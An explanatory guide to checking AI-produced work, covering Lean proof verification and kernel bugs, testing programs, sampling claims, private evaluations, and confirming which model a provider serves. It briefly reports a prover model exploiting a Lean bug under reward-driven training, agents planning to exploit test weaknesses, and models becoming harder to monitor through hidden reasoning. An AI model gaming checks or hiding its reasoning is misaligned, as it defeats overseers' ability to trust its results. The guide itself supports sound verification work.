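Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how its staff checked the agents' proof. The agents' platform had tested each of the 29,511 theorems separately, assuming that the theorems it relied on were true. That isn't enough, because two theorems could each rely on the other. The team therefore recompiled everything as a single project, set to fail if any step was missing. A tool called comparator confirmed that the agents had proved exactly the theorem stated in a short reference file. A second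 proof checker, nanoda, written by an outside programmer in a different language, also accepted the proof.

Anyone can repeat these checks, but a full build takes nearly six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 gigabytes of memory. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a separate project to formalise the theorem, tried it at Anthropic's request and quickly ran out of memory. In Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), he recalls that he refused to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic provided a bigger machine.

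### Axioms and faulty kernels

An axiom is a statement that a proof uses without proving it. Lean's mathematical library rests on three standard axioms, and a single command lists every axiom behind a given theorem. This check is useful because Lean's editor can show its usual blue ticks beside a worthless proof. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, presents an example. Two parts of Lean produced different results for an invalid slice of a piece of text. This created a contradiction, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. The list of axioms revealed the problem because it included a fourth axiom, which assumes that Lean's compiler is correct.

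The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI help. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that a week-old version of nanoda accepted it too, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had just fixed. The Lean team fixed the kernel an hour after someone reported the problem.

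Paulson (2026), who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, doubts in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that second checkers are worth the trouble. Paulson knew of no case in which a second checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. The Collatz case is a partial counterexample, since an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. But anyone determined to get a false proof accepted can look for a bug in each checker, so users need current versions of both the kernel and the second checker.

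A stronger remedy is a checker that has itself been proved reliable. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one such checker, or kernel, called con-leche. Under close supervision, Claude wrote both con-leche and a formal proof that it never accepts a contradiction. The proof assumes that standard set theory is free of contradictions. It also doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program, so the Lean team made a second version in another programming language. A single command now runs both versions and Lean's other kernels. Con-leche checks Lean's main mathematical library in about 100 seconds, though de Moura warns that the current approach won't scale to the largest AI-written proofs.

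When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians checked it with con-leche. Breitner, who supervised the work on the checker, had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). DeepSeek's Prover V2 did exploit one in 2025, but it had been trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded anything that passed the check.

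### Whether the statement is the right one

A wrong statement is now probably a bigger risk than a wrong kernel. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one somebody intended, as The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* points out. Buzzard's example is a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ.

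Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. Anyone who knows Lean would notice the mistake in a statement this short. Anthropic's statement was also short, and its agents used it to derive the version already in Lean's library, which experts had checked.

The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, another huge proof, is much harder to assess in this way. These groups are the building blocks of symmetry, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The theorem is that each one either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), from the AI company Axiom, announces that the company's staff and dozens of AI agents turned the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

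In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that their formalization exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. One affected a published argument for an important step, which they had to prove another way. Formal checking can therefore find faults that expert readers have missed.

But the statement that Axiom proved depends on about 5,600 lines of an AI-written library, including definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully, and thinks the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's agents managed to prove it. The proof is better evidence against missing groups than against extra ones. If the list left out a group, the theorem would be false, and a sound kernel would reject any proof of it. If a faulty definition let extra groups onto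 the list, the theorem would be weaker than intended, but the agents could still have proved it.

A less careful reader may simply assume that the Lean code released with a paper proves its main theorem. OpenAI supplied Lean code with 290 of the mathematics papers it released in October 2026. In about 38 cases, the code doesn't even state the main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. In *The Footprint Moved*, Artificial Wasteland describes a similar problem on its own website, which had presented 26 Lean files as machine-checked results. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the site overstated what the files proved.

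A formal proof may also differ from the written proof published with it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this happened with OpenAI's result on the equations for fluid flow. Someone who only needs the theorem can rely on the Lean version if it states the theorem correctly, but anyone who wants to learn from or reuse the written proof still has to check it. Formal proofs also don't help much with understanding. Anthropic published its 13 million lines without comments, and the STOC conference now requires authors to explain their papers on video.

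### Testing a program

Few questions that a housing association asks a model can be stated in Lean. The main exceptions are strict rules for software, such as a rule that the payment system must never pay the same invoice twice. A formal proof could show that a program follows this rule for every possible invoice, but it would take specialist work. In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) classes whether code passes a particular test as easy to verify, and whether it does everything its specification requires as hard to verify.

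Tests cover only the cases somebody tries, so it helps to try many. The association could generate 10,000 random invoices, some of them duplicates, and check that the program never pays one twice. It could also run the old and new programs on last year's invoices and examine every difference in the results. Tests can still miss rare cases. If a model speeds up the program by removing the step that caps very large charges, every test with ordinary charges will still pass.

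If a model's program is wrong about what the job requires, the model's tests may be wrong in the same way. Staff should therefore write down the correct results for a few invoices before they look at the program or the tests.

### Repeating an analysis

Suppose a model analyses repair records and reports that fixing damp takes 18 days on average. Running its code again shows only that the code produces that number. A better check is to give the raw records and the question to an analyst who hasn't seen the code. She might get 31 days, because the model left out unfinished repairs, which tended to be the slowest. Resolving the difference means deciding how to count unfinished repairs, which is probably the most useful part of the check.

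Invented data can expose mistakes in the code. If somebody edits the records so that every repair takes exactly 20 days, the analysis should report 20. If the model's results show longer waits on one estate than another, somebody can shuffle the estates' names at random among the repairs. The difference should then mostly disappear, and if it doesn't, something in the code is creating it. These tests don't show whether the contractors recorded the dates honestly.

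### Following claims to their sources

For written answers, Cunningham suggests asking the model for both an answer and a way to verify it. The association could ask for the document, page and exact passage behind each factual claim. A program can then confirm that the passage is in the document. A person still has to check that the passage supports the claim, because a model might write that a contractor must finish within 28 days and correctly quote a clause saying that the contractor should aim to finish in that time.

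A passage can also support a claim and still be wrong. A reader can check what the parties to a contract agreed by reading the original document, but to check whether a damp treatment works, the reader also has to examine the evidence behind the source's claim.

A reader has to start from the source to find what a summary left out. With a 60-page lease, she could pick five pages at random, note anything a tenant would need to know, and check whether the summary mentions it.

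### What a random sample can show

Few people have time to check all 400 claims in a long report, but they can learn a lot by checking 100 if they choose them at random. They need to number the claims and use a random number generator, because neither a person nor the model can be trusted to pick fairly.

If a share *p* of the claims are wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones all turn out to be right is about

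(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At an error rate of 3%, the chance of finding no errors in 100 claims is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8%. A reader who finds none can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. More generally, the upper limit after *n* checks without an error is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

So 30 clean checks give a limit of about 10%, and 300 give 1%. If the reader finds one error in 100 claims, the limit rises to 4.7%, and if she finds two, to 6.2%. For a report with only 400 claims, 100 clean checks limit the number of wrong claims to ten, slightly fewer than the formula gives.

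The calculation covers only errors that the checker would recognise. If she notices only half of the errors, 100 checks that find none put the upper limit on the error rate at about 6%. The calculation also counts a misspelt street name and a wrong fire-safety rule equally. She should therefore check every claim the decision depends on and a random sample of the rest.

People more often look up only what seems doubtful. Suppose a manager finds 40 of the 400 claims suspicious, checks them all and corrects five. The report is now better, but she has learned almost nothing about the other 360 claims. Her checks would have come out the same whether those were all right or 60 of them were wrong but sounded plausible, so she can't use the results to calculate a limit on the errors that remain. If 60 were wrong, checking 100 of the 360 at random would find about 17 of them.

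Suspicion is an especially poor guide to a fluent model's mistakes, which people in the experiment by Palod and colleagues often accepted.

### A small private evaluation

Readers can use a random sample to judge one report, while a group can use a private evaluation to decide which model to use for the next hundred. Fifty recent tasks chosen at random from the group's real work are enough to start with, compared with the 1,500 invoices it would collect to train a model. A few tasks should lack a necessary document, so that the right response is to say that it's missing.

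Staff write down what a good answer must contain before any model attempts the tasks. They then give several models the same tasks and instructions, remove the models' names from the answers, and shuffle the answers before marking them. If marking an answer takes five minutes, comparing three models on 50 tasks takes 12.5 hours. Staff also record the date and the exact version of each model so that they can repeat the test when a provider announces a new version.

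Fifty tasks are enough to tell a good model from a poor one, but not to tell which of two good models is better. A model that gets 45 of 50 right could plausibly have a true success rate from 78% to 97%. A group choosing between two models that both score about 90% should pick the cheaper one or test them on more tasks.

A private evaluation loses much of its value if the answers leak. The group has to send the tasks to a rented model, but it can keep the marking standards on its own computers and choose a service whose terms forbid training on customers' data. It should also replace some of the tasks from time to time.

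Public benchmarks are useful for drawing up a shortlist, but they can't replace this work. Their questions and answers can end up in training data, and developers have an incentive to optimize for the benchmarks they know customers look at. Most importantly, good results on one kind of work may not carry over to another, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose strength in programming didn't extend to Japanese finance. No public benchmark includes the association's own rule about whether damp takes priority over a broken lift.

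### Asking a second model

A second model can find some errors, but its agreement is weak evidence when both models tend to make the same mistakes. In Anthropic's Fermat project, agents usually checked whether a statement was true before other agents tried to prove it, which caught several false statements early. One agent approved a false statement because it had cancelled a term on the wrong side of an equation, and it found the mistake only after another agent objected. Lean would have rejected any faulty proof that the agents missed, but a group that uses a second model to check a letter or a repair plan has no similar safeguard.

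The second model should get the question and the documents, but not the first model's answer, which might sway it. It should also be a different model, because models tend to prefer their own output. The group can use the disagreements to decide which answers people should check. Suppose two models each assess 1,000 invoices and disagree on 80. An officer reviews all 80, along with 100 randomly chosen invoices on which the models agree. If she finds no mistakes in those 100, she can be 95% confident that no more than about 27 of the 920 agreed answers are wrong.

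### Reading the model's reasoning

Where a provider shows a model's written reasoning, reading it takes only time. A reader may find that the model used last year's contract, misread the question or planned to exploit a weakness in the test. Problems like these are good reasons to reject the answer.

Sensible-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, and many providers show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The association can still look for mistakes in written reasoning, but it shouldn't skip other checks because the reasoning looks good.

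### Outside evaluators

Individuals and small groups can't test a model for everything, so they partly rely on organisations that specialise in testing. One is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the British government set it up in 2023 and that it has since studied more than 30 frontier systems. The government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that AISI tests leading models before and after release and works with their developers to strengthen safeguards.

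AISI is publicly funded, so it doesn't rely on AI companies as paying customers, but it needs their cooperation to test a model before release. A government may also want good relations with companies that invest in the country. AISI concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so its results are little help in judging whether a model reads contracts correctly.

Private funding can create a more obvious conflict of interest. OpenAI paid the research group Epoch AI to build FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on it. Readers couldn't rule out that OpenAI had misused its access, though these facts don't show that it did. Before relying on an evaluation, a group should find out who paid for it, whether the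 developer saw the questions, and whether the evaluator was free to publish a bad result. It should also check which version of the model was tested, since the provider may now be serving a different one.

### Confirming which model is being served

Customers who use an open-weight model on somebody else's servers can compare its answers with those of a copy they know to be genuine. A single different answer means little, since even the same model's answers vary. Repeated attempts give stronger evidence. If the genuine copy recommends paying a borderline invoice in 140 of 200 attempts and the hosted model does so in 110 of 200, a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 500 comparisons if the two models were the same.

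In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin used a more sophisticated version of this comparison to test 31 services hosting Meta's Llama models, and found that 11 gave measurably different answers from the weights Meta had published. A host may compress a model to save memory or use different settings, so a difference doesn't necessarily mean that the service is cheating or that its answers are worse. Customers of a proprietary model have no genuine copy to test against, so they can only compare its current answers with ones they saved earlier, which can show that something has changed but not what.

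Secure hardware can give stronger evidence. A protected chip calculates a fingerprint of the software and weights loaded onto it, and signs the fingerprint with a key built in at the factory. The customer's computer then compares this fingerprint with the one the provider has published. The two will differ if the weights have been changed, or if the hidden instructions and filters have been changed and the fingerprint covers them. The protection usually slows a large model by only a few percent. Customers still have to trust the chip's maker and anyone who can physically reach the machine. In 2025, researchers extracted signing keys from protected systems with equipment costing less than $1,000.

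A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the weights and sends each answer with a short proof that those weights produced it. The customer can check the proof quickly without seeing the weights, but producing it is slow. zkLLM, a system published in 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Even a method a hundred times faster would take up to nine seconds, and the leading models are far larger. Such proofs might suit an occasional important decision, or a random sample of answers, before they suit everyday use.

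Both methods need the provider's cooperation. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, a response to the hidden filter in Claude Fable 5, proposes that AI companies make simpler commitments in the meantime. They would pledge not to alter answers secretly for particular users or subjects, to disclose any such changes prominently, and to apply their published standards to the whole service, including its filters and hidden instructions, not just the trained model. An employee who saw the company break the pledge would then have a clear reason to speak out. Forethought accepts that pledges offer fairly weak protection and expects outside verification to replace them eventually.

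It also warns that a provider could single out one political party, or one person. A customer who tests only from her own account might never find out that other people get different answers. Two housing associations could check for this by sending the same questions from separate accounts and comparing the answers, though they would miss a change that affected both.

### Matching the check to the job

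Which checks are practical depends on the job and on who is checking. The stronger checks are worth doing when a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse.

| Situation | One person | Small group | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mathematical proof | Read the formal statement, list the axioms and run Lean's kernels | Ask an expert to check the definitions as well | Rebuild very large proofs on rented machines and have several experts check the definitions |
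| A program | Write down a few correct results before seeing the code | Add random tests and compare the program with the old one | Commission formal proofs of the most important rules |
| Figures from data | Recalculate one or two by hand | Have a colleague repeat the analysis from the raw records | Use a separate team, and test the code on invented data |
| A report with sources | Check the claims that matter most and 30 random others | Check the claims that matter most and 100 random others | Check 300 random claims, and sample the sources for omissions |
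| Many routine decisions | Record how past recommendations turned out | Build a 50-task private evaluation and check random decisions each month | Use several hundred tasks and bring in outside markers |
| A plan whose results will take years | Ask for the case against it and check its factual claims | Have staff draft their own plans before reading the model's | Consult independent experts and record predictions to check each year |
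| A rented model that may have changed | Rerun ten saved questions | Rerun the private evaluation and compare results with another customer | Require notice of changes and hardware fingerprints in the contract |
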